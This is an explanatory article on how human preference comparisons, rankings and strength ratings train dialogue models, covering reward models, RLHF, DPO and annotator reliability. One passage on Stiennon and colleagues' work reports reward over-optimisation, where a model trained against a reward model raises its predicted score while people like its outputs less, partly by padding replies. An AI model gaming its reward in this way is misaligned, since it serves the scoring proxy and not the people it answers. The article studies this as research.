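# Human preference rankings and annotator quality in the training of dialogue models

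## What are preference rankings and demonstrations, and how do they train a dialogue model?

A dialogue model is a language model that replies to people's messages, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers first train them to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This first stage, called pretraining, does not by itself produce a model that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that, when asked "What is the capital of France?", continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. The later stages that turn this text predictor into a dialogue model are called post-training.

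Post-training has traditionally used two forms of human work. People write or select good replies, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate, and they judge existing replies. A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two replies to the same prompt is better, and a ranking is an ordering of several replies from best to worst. Developers hire or recruit annotators, whom many papers call labellers, to write, compare or rate replies.

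### One prompt and four replies

Suppose a user writes: "My bread dough hasn't risen after two hours. Can I save it?" Here are four candidate replies.

| Reply | Content |
|---|---|
| A | "Probably. Cold dough rises slowly, so put the bowl somewhere warm and wait another hour. If nothing happens, the yeast was dead: stir fresh yeast into a little lukewarm water, knead it in and let the dough rise again." |
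| B | "Yes. Put it somewhere warm and give it more time." |
| C | "Bread is one of the oldest prepared foods, and bakers have many ways of making it." |
| D | A full page of confident advice under neat headings. Its main step is to knead in a cup of boiling water "to wake the yeast", which would kill the yeast. |

An annotator who writes a demonstration sees only the prompt and has to write something like reply A, which takes some knowledge of dough. For a comparison, the annotator reads two replies, say B and D, and picks B. B is then the chosen reply and D the rejected one. The label records which reply the annotator preferred, but not the quality gap, meaning how much better B is than D. For a ranking, the annotator puts all four replies in order: A, B, C, D. For scores, the annotator gives each reply a number on a fixed scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the four replies might get 7, 5, 2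 and 1.

Nearly anyone who reads all four replies carefully will rank A first, but annotators could reasonably disagree about whether C or D is worse, since C is useless and D is harmful. An annotator who skims could easily rank D first because it is the longest and looks the most thorough.

Real projects combine the formats. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write demonstrations, rank four to nine replies per prompt, and rate single replies from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a chat window that showed two replies at each turn and asked the person to pick the more helpful and honest one.

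### Imitating a demonstration

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to make the demonstrations more probable. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces reply y to prompt x. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is then

L_SFT = −log π(y | x),

averaged over all the demonstrations, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write it. A model produces a reply token by token, so π(y | x) is a product of token probabilities. If a three-token reply has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02 (all logarithms here are natural ones). Raising any of the three lowers the loss. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

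If reply A is the demonstration, this formula uses only A, not replies B, C or D. The training data don't indicate that D is worse than B.

### From a comparison to a score

Because a comparison doesn't provide text to imitate, developers use it to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the score r. They usually build the reward model from the SFT model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs the score. They then need a rule that connects scores to people's choices.

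The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 with a long use in ranking sports teams. It gives each competitor i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j to i's share of the total:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A competitor of strength 3 thus beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Scores are easier to handle if they can take any value, including negative ones, so one writes p_i = exp(r_i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) then gives

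P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, and adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Chess ratings have the same structure: a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds, as Askell and colleagues note, to winning 64% of the time.

To train the reward model, developers look for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, this means minimising −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where r_good is the score of the chosen reply and r_bad that of the rejected one. Written out, the loss is

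L_RM = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)).

Take an annotator who chose A over D, and three reward models that disagree about the pair.

| Prediction | Score of A | Score of D | Probability that A wins | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −1 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Wrong | −1 | 2 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a training step pushes A's score up and D's down. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely changes the scores, while a confident mistake produces a push about twenty times as strong. To train on a ranking of more than two replies, developers can split it into pairs and apply the same loss, or use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole orderings.

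The Bradley–Terry formula is harder to apply here than in sport. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward models with public chatbot arenas, where visitors vote between two anonymous models. In one such arena, 130 models had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each, enough to determine every model's score from its results. A reply in a training set is typically compared with only one other reply, once, so the reward model has to infer its score from what its text has in common with other texts. The reward model must also score replies no annotator has read. Sun and colleagues add that the Bradley–Terry form is convenient but not essential, because a reward model only has to put replies in the right order to choose good ones.

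The formula also contains an assumption about human error. If two scores are close, it predicts that annotators will split almost evenly, which is reasonable. As the gap grows, however, the predicted error rate falls to zero, and people slip on easy items too. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. Call the share of items that an annotator judges with care the annotator's attentiveness, η. The probability of a label for i over j then becomes

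ησ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − η)/2.

With η = 0.9, the 95.3% for A over D drops to 90.7%, and no gap can raise it above 95%. This correction covers random errors, which have no consistent direction, but not systematic ones, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. A reward model can learn such a habit as if it were a real preference. Two common checks on labels are inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label, and self-consistency, which is how often one annotator repeats a label when shown the same item again.

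### Training on the scores, and the penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the dialogue model. The model receives a prompt and generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the dialogue model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. These are on-policy replies, meaning that they come from the very model in training. The full reward has a second term:

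R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)].

Here π is the current model and π_SFT is the model at the start of this stage. The logarithm measures how much more likely the reply has become, and the constant β scales the penalty. With β = 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points of reward, and one that has become a thousand times as likely loses 0.69. The logarithm averaged over the current model's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so papers call this a KL penalty.

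Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, say the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one type of output and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted. They also trained summarising models against one reward model with progressively weaker penalties, and asked annotators to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted scores kept rising but annotators preferred the summaries less often, until the reward model was anti-correlated with human judgement.

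One weakness of their reward models shows how this can happen. When annotators had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A dialogue model trained without restraint against such a reward model can gain reward by padding its replies, and would drift towards reply D.

### Doing without the reward model

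Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the model that maximises reward minus KL penalty makes each reply's probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. Solved for r, this equation expresses the score through the model's own probabilities, as β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both replies answer the same prompt, so that quantity cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives

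L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_good | x)/π_ref(y_good | x)] − β log[π(y_bad | x)/π_ref(y_bad | x)] ).

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen reply has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. Multiplying by β turns both into scores, and β has the same role here as in the KL penalty. The outer −log σ is the reward-model loss, applied to these scores instead of a separate model's output. At the start of training both ratios equal 1, so the scores are equal and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of reply A and halves that of reply D, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can also fall when the chosen reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

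As with the reward model, pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the strongest corrections. Rafailov and colleagues report that a cruder version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. DPO doesn't need new replies to be generated during training and is much simpler to run than RLHF. The equivalence between the two depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, though, and Pan and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, the two methods may produce very different models.

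### Where the method came from and where it stands

Christiano and colleagues developed the approach for simulated robots and Atari games, not for text. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The system learned most of the tasks from comparisons on less than 1% of its behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people could recognise even though nobody knew how to write a scoring rule for it. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some tasks and equally useful for learning.

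Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, using about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI then extended the method to general instructions. They trained InstructGPT using demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000, and another 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning. Annotators preferred the replies of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a pretrained model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, and OpenAI said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

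Preference training has since become one part of a longer process. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert divides post-training into SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a maths problem. The proportions vary. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, then about a million comparisons, and verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, put more emphasis on verifiable rewards, with large-scale training on checkable problems early on, and added preference-based reward models in the last stage to refine the result. Some newer recipes train separate specialist models, nine of them for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and then merge their skills into one model.

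The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their full training recipes, so the share of comparisons that come from humans is unknown. In open recipes, many comparisons now come from AI judges, which are language models that compare or score replies in place of people. According to Lambert, preference training is mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The bread question is an example, because no program can check that reply A is better than reply B.

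## How much does one ranking tell the learner?

An annotator who ranks the four bread replies in the order A, B, C, D compares every pair, six in all. The learner (the reward model or, in DPO, the dialogue model itself) still gets less from this ranking than from six separate comparisons.

### Counting the possible answers

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an annotator never makes a mistake, a judgement with N equally likely outcomes carries log₂ N bits. Four replies can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a full ranking of them carries log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits.

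| Judgement | Replies to read | Possible answers | Bits, at most | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Best two of four, in order | 4 | 12 | 3.58 | 5 |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 24 | 4.58 | 6 |
| Full ranking of nine | 9 | 362,880 | 18.47 | 36 |

The six pairs carry 4.58 bits rather than 6 because they are not independent. If the annotator ranks A over B and B over C, then A must also rank over C, so that pair adds no information. Six independent yes-or-no answers could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only 24 of those are orderings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

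All these figures are upper limits, since a predictable answer carries little information. If a reward model already gives A a 95.3% chance of beating D, the annotator's answer provides just over a quarter of a bit on average. An annotator who gives a partial ranking, naming only the best two bread replies in order, provides 3.58 of the full ranking's 4.58 bits. This also avoids the choice between the useless C and the harmful D, on which careful people may disagree.

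### The probability of a ranking

Real annotators do make mistakes and do disagree, so training needs a probability for every possible ranking. The Plackett–Luce model supplies one by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all K replies, then the best of those left, and so on down the list. At each step, a reply's chance is its share of the total strength still in play, just as in the Bradley–Terry model. For replies numbered from best to worst,

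P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ₖ exp(r_k) / [exp(r_k) + exp(r_{k+1}) + … + exp(r_K)],

where the product runs over k = 1 to K and the last factor is always 1. With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a reward model scores the bread replies A = 2, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −1. Their strengths, exp(r), are then 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37.

| Step | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A out of A, B, C, D | 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.644 |
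| 2 | B out of B, C, D | 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.665 |
| 3 | C out of C, D | 1 / 1.37 = 0.731 |

The product is 0.313, so the loss for this ranking is −log 0.313 = 1.16. If an annotator skims and puts the long, confident D first but orders the rest correctly, the resulting ranking has a probability of 0.016 and a loss of 4.16.

Multiplying the six Bradley–Terry probabilities instead, as if the pairs were independent, gives the careful ranking a probability of 0.289, which is too low. Treating the pairs as independent assigns some probability to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce.

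Noise also affects how much information each kind of judgement provides. Fisher information measures how precisely noisy answers determine the underlying scores. If all the replies are equally good, and so equally likely to be chosen, a choice among m replies under Plackett–Luce provides 1 − 1/m units of information in total. A comparison therefore provides 0.5 units, and picking the best of four provides 0.75. A full ranking of four consists of a choice among four, one among three and one among two, which provide 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.92 units. This is equivalent to about 3.8 independent comparisons, although the ranking orders 6 pairs. A ranking of nine orders 36 pairs and is equivalent to about 12 independent comparisons.

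Picking only the winner gives less than 1 unit, however long the list. Two theoretical papers found the same limit in general form. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) considers a learner that must find a nearly best option among n by asking about sets of k. If it sees only the winner of each set, the number of questions it needs is of the same order for every k, including k = 2. If it sees the top few in order, it needs fewer questions. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) extends the winner-only result to ordering all n options.

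The order below first place also helped in a simulated robot-control study. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had an algorithm ask simulated users 25 questions about driving on a highway or landing a spacecraft. The users' answers came from a known reward function. They saw three or five possible movements at a time, and either picked the best or ranked them all. The algorithm recovered the reward function faster from rankings at both list lengths, and ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. These results fit the bit counts, which are log₂ 6 = 2.58 for ranking three and log₂ 5 = 2.32 for picking from five. Simulated users do not tire, however, and when the team had 15 real people train a physical robot, it asked them only to choose between two movements.

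### How InstructGPT used rankings

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four replies gave 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36, so their 33,000 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. They trained the reward model on these pairs, not on whole rankings, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. This happened because the pairs overlapped. Each of nine replies appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the same text could contribute to eight separate updates. The team then put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, so that they contributed to the same update. The model stopped overfitting and predicted held-out comparisons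 much better. The change also reduced computation, because the model could process each of the nine replies once instead of handling 36 pairs one by one.

Their loss averages over the pairs of responses to each prompt, so a ranking of nine responses has the same weight in training as a ranking of four, although it can hold four times as many bits of information.

### Do longer rankings come with better guarantees?

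For some years, mathematical guarantees did not improve as rankings grew longer, although one would expect them to. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed a reward model that scores a reply as a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and reply, assuming that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly. It compared two ways of fitting the weights to n rankings: maximising the Plackett–Luce probability of whole rankings, or splitting the rankings into pairs as InstructGPT did. Both recover the true weights as n grows. But for whole rankings of K replies, the proven upper limit on the error is proportional to K²√(d/n), which is four times as large for eight replies as for four.

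The error does not necessarily rise when its upper limit does, and Zhu and colleagues thought their limit was probably loose. They also proved that, with enough data, fitting whole rankings is more precise than fitting pairs. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, whole rankings gave the smaller error, and the advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4. Other guarantees also worsened as K grew. The one in *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) worsens with K³, according to a later tabulation by Lee, Yi and Oh.

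These three obtained a guarantee that improves. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, measure the shortfall: how much less true reward the learner's chosen replies earn than the best available ones. If annotators complete T rankings of K replies each, the main term of their limit on the shortfall is proportional to

d / √(KT),

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of the rankings thus helps as much as doubling their number. The authors also proved that no method can push the shortfall below the order of d/(K√T), which leaves room for a still better result.

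Two changes led to this result. First, the algorithm chooses which replies the annotator sees. It starts with the pair whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most, then adds replies one at a time as long as the average uncertainty of the set does not fall. Second, the proof separates a warm-up phase, when the learner is still very uncertain, from the later rounds. Earlier proofs used worst-case estimates throughout, which introduced a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. In the new proof, this factor affects only a term that becomes negligible as T grows.

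The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of known, fixed features, but a real reward model's features change during training. Prompts must come from one unchanging distribution. Most importantly for rankings, annotators must follow the Plackett–Luce model at every list length, which means someone sorting nine replies is no more careless than someone comparing two.

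The experiments in Lee and colleagues do not test that last assumption, because their annotators followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly by construction. Some experiments used synthetic data, and in the others a reward model, not a person, ranked real answers to 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets. The shortfall decreased with K in every experiment.

### Whole rankings or pairs?

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of robot learning, points out that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the joint structure. Listwise training instead applies the Plackett–Luce loss to the entire ranking. It also works without a separate reward model, because the part of the DPO score that depends only on the prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of every Plackett–Luce fraction by the same factor, so it cancels at each step, just as it does for a pair. *Distributionally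 Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out the resulting loss and confirms that it becomes ordinary DPO when the ranking contains only two responses (K = 2).

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler method, PRO. It scores each reply by the model's average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and adds the SFT loss on the top-ranked reply to keep the text fluent. A related method, LiPO, weights each pair of replies by how much it matters to a chosen measure of ranking quality (*Follow the Winners*, 2026).

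Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on a public set of human comparisons. They then extended each comparison to a ranking of three replies by adding one from Alpaca-7B or the much stronger ChatGPT. One reward model ordered the three replies, and another graded the results.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.8 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| With an Alpaca reply added | 57.7 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
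| With a ChatGPT reply added | 63.8 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

In the two lower rows, SFT imitates whichever of the three replies the first reward model scored highest. Most of the improvement in the table comes from having better replies to imitate rather than from longer rankings. Adding ChatGPT's replies raised SFT's score by 15 points, while PRO's lead over SFT on the same data was about 4 points. With Alpaca's replies, DPO scored slightly higher than PRO.

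Song and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing one part of the method at a time, and the results make the lower places in the ranking look even less important. When they kept only the first Plackett–Luce step, which compares the best reply with the rest, the grade fell by 0.6 points with Alpaca's replies and by 0.2 with ChatGPT's. Picking only the best of the three replies would therefore have worked almost as well here, though with so few replies the first step leaves only one pair unranked.

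Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, argue more broadly against reducing preference data to pairs. They note that researchers often score several replies with a reward model but keep only the best and the worst, discarding the rest of the order. Their method can learn from a single best choice or an ordered top few, without inventing an order for the remaining replies. They report that it beat competing methods on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

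The theoretical work is also mixed. Zhu and colleagues found whole rankings more precise than pairs for a given set of data. Lee and colleagues, whose algorithm also chooses the data, found that pairs did as well or better. In a synthetic test with up to five replies per ranking, the shortfall after 200 rounds was 0.02 with pairs and 0.04 with whole rankings. The algorithm can calculate exactly which replies to show next when it uses pairs, but with whole rankings it has to approximate an average over many possible orders. The choice of loss seems to matter less than keeping the pairs from one prompt together and having good replies to rank.

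### Choosing which comparisons to buy

A project with a limited budget for judgements can also save money by skipping comparisons with obvious answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first reply wins, so it is greatest at p = 0.5. With the scores above, comparing C and D gives more than four times as much information as comparing A and D.

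In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared eight ways of choosing and scoring pairs. They simulated 100 items with known values and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with those values. The usual method, random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit, did poorly when comparisons were few. Their own method, Swiss InfoGain, did best. It works in rounds like a Swiss chess tournament, and after each round it pairs the items for which p(1 − p) is highest. The usual method needed more than 17,500 random comparisons to overtake it.

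The size of the saving is unclear. The paper reports around 550 comparisons for Swiss InfoGain in one experiment and an average of just under 2,500 in another, and the claimed saving of about 86% uses the second figure. More seriously, the algorithm as printed calculates p from the items' true values, which a real learner doesn't know. If the simulation did the same, its result is too favourable.

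The setting also differs from reward modelling. With 550 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears in 11 on average, while a reply in a training set usually appears in only one. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say their methods help assemble comparisons but do not replace the Bradley–Terry model, because a reward model must also spread what it learns from whole items over their parts, which for a language model means every token.

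In the test by Lee and colleagues, which is simulated but closer to reward modelling, random sets of five replies left a shortfall of 0.07 to 0.08, at least twice that of the chosen sets. Choosing sets is difficult because there are so many of them, with 3.9 million possible sets of four among 100 replies. Thekumparampil and colleagues therefore search a random selection of sets at each step instead of all of them.

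Adaptive selection also slows down data collection. A project can prepare random pairs in advance and send them to hundreds of annotators at once, but in a tournament it has to wait for each round's answers before choosing the next pairs. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this delay by choosing informative comparisons in batches, which people can answer in parallel.

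### The annotator's time and errors

The guarantees above are stated in terms of the number of rankings, but a project pays for annotators' time. In the formula of Lee and colleagues, KT is also the total number of replies that annotators read. Two comparisons and one ranking of four replies require the same amount of reading, and the main term of the guarantee is the same for both. The constant factors that the formula omits favour the ranking. In the toss-up calculation, two comparisons provide 1 unit of information and a ranking of four provides 1.92, so the ranking could lose almost half its information to carelessness and still provide as much as the two comparisons.

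After reading the replies, the annotator also has to sort them, and the bit counts set the minimum number of mental comparisons this requires. Each mental comparison has two outcomes, so sorting four replies can take five comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19. At five comparisons, a ranking of four provides 0.38 units per mental comparison, less than the 0.5 from a separate comparison. Rankings are therefore more efficient when reading takes most of the time and judging is quick. Separate comparisons may be better when judging is hard, as with two long, plausible arguments. They also cover more prompts for the same amount of reading, which matters because many labels on one prompt are no substitute for labels on many prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues' overfitting problem illustrates.

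A single misplaced reply in a ranking can make several pairwise comparisons wrong. An annotator who puts D, the worst of four replies, first gets three of the six pairs wrong, and the same mistake in a ranking of nine gets eight pairs wrong. Such mistakes probably become more common as the list grows, because people can hold only a few items in mind. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options at a time, fewer than the nine that some InstructGPT labellers had to rank. Those labellers, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so even good rankings carry much less information than the error-free maximum. On these figures, four or five replies seems a sensible length, but the right number depends on how quickly attention falls as lists grow, which neither the proofs nor the simulations measure.

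## What do strength ratings, written reasons and edits add to a ranking?

The ranking A, B, C, D for the four bread replies does not show how much better A is than B, or that D contains a step that would kill the yeast. An annotator who has already read the replies can add this information with some extra work, by rating the strength of a preference, scoring each reply, writing a reason or correcting the text.

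### Strength ratings in the loss

In *Llama 2* (2023), researchers at Meta described how they trained a dialogue model on over a million comparisons. Annotators picked the better reply and then called it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). To use these ratings, the team subtracted a margin m from the score difference in the reward-model loss:

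L = −log σ(r_good − r_bad − m).

In one version, m was 3, 2, 1 or 0 for the four ratings, so the reward model had to score very different replies further apart than similar ones. If it scores bread reply A at 2 and D at −1, a lead of 3 points, the loss without a margin is only 0.049. If the annotator called A significantly better, the margin of 3 cancels the lead. The loss rises to 0.693, and the model gets as strong a correction as if it had scored the two replies equally with no margin. If the annotator called A slightly better, the margin is 1 and the loss is only 0.127.

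The team also tried smaller margins, from 1 down to 0, and measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators on new comparisons.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

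The margins raised overall accuracy by half a point at most, with the largest gain on the clearest pairs. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which the researchers thought could cause problems in the later reinforcement learning.

The first row of the table suggests why the gain was so small. That reward model was trained without strength ratings, yet it agreed with annotators far more often on pairs where they had rated one response significantly better. The ratings therefore contain information, but the reward model had already learned part of it from the plain comparisons.

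Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the strength outside the logarithm instead:

L = −m log σ(r_good − r_bad),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. The two losses behave differently once the model has the order right, as the strength of the correction shows for a pair with m = 3.

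| Lead of the chosen reply | No strength | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

The margin loss keeps widening the lead until it is well above 3 points, a distance that the developers chose, not the annotator. The scaled loss mostly affects pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with each loss on about 6,800 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The score was 91.5 with either the ordinary loss or the margin loss, and 92.7 with the scaled loss.

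The advantage almost disappeared when they used the same three losses in DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts scored by an AI judge, the resulting dialogue models scored 52.8 without strength ratings, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with scaling, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points.

### How far to trust a strength rating

If strength ratings are informative, people should repeat their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one generated with access to their personal details and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of the pairs overall, in 73.9% (34 of 46) of those they had first rated "much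 better" and in 58.6% (17 of 29) of those they had rated "slightly better".

These samples are too small to establish the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84% for the strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for the slight ones, and even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 75 answers from ten people as independent. The direction of the difference does match the Llama 2 results, which rest on far more data. The researchers then used only the strong preferences for their reward model. This left them with 291 of 673 pairs, so they gave up more than half of their data to get cleaner labels.

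Annotators also use the strength scale differently. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on direction and strength together was only 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs whose labels were widely spread or averaged near zero. Selecting labels for their agreement always raises agreement, so the 0.878 is little evidence of how reliably a single annotator rates strength.

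The firm that supplies the annotators may also affect strength ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 comparisons with strength ratings through two firms. One firm handled the general, science and code prompts, and its annotators most often rated one reply "better" than the other. The second firm handled the multilingual prompts, and its annotators' ratings clustered around no difference. The first firm may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the replies were closer in quality. In either case, a loss that uses the ratings without adjustment gives more weight to the first firm's comparisons.

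### Better measures of strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid this problem by comparing strength ratings only within one annotator's work. Their method ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and applies the Plackett–Luce loss to that ranking, using the score difference between the chosen and rejected replies in place of a single score. It also adds an item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of every ranking, so that each chosen reply has to outscore the rejected one.

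They tested the method on MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair and rated their preference as slight or clear. Averaged over 30 training runs, using these ratings raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 0.6 points. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). When they instead measured strength by how many of the four annotators agreed, the gain was 3.0 points, and the reward model needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match ordinary training. The time annotators took to answer was not a useful measure of strength in this dataset.

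Agreement among annotators is a natural measure of preference strength under the Bradley–Terry model, where fewer people choose the worse reply as the quality gap grows. It also averages out individual mistakes. But it requires four people to judge the same pair, and a project could instead use those four judgements to label four different pairs.

A further difficulty is that some prompts are vaguer than others, so the same quality gap can produce firm agreement on one prompt and a near-even split on another. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore divide the score difference, after subtracting the margin, by a number q that depends on the prompt:

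(score difference − margin) / q.

A large q makes the loss less sensitive to a prompt's labels. One comparison per prompt cannot determine q, because a noisy prompt and a small quality gap look the same in a single label. The team therefore trained a small network on all the prompts to predict q from each prompt's features. They also divided each reply's DPO score by the reply's length. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter model's replies beat those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, with a reward model as the judge.

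| Training method | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margins | 54.8% |
| Margins and q | 55.8% |
| Margins and length correction | 56.6% |
| Margins, q and length correction | 65.3% |
| SimPO (length correction, no strength ratings) | 58.9% |

Margins alone again helped only a little, and the win rate with a one-billion-parameter model was just 50.6%. The full combination did much better, but each figure comes from a single training run. The method also needs five extra models to estimate q.

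Annotators could also say which of two preferences is stronger, without using a numerical scale. Chittepu and Singhal (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, used such judgements to set the margins in DPO and reported better replies than other margin methods produced. The judgements came from scores already in the data or from a language model, so the result does not show how well people would do this task.

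### Scores for single replies

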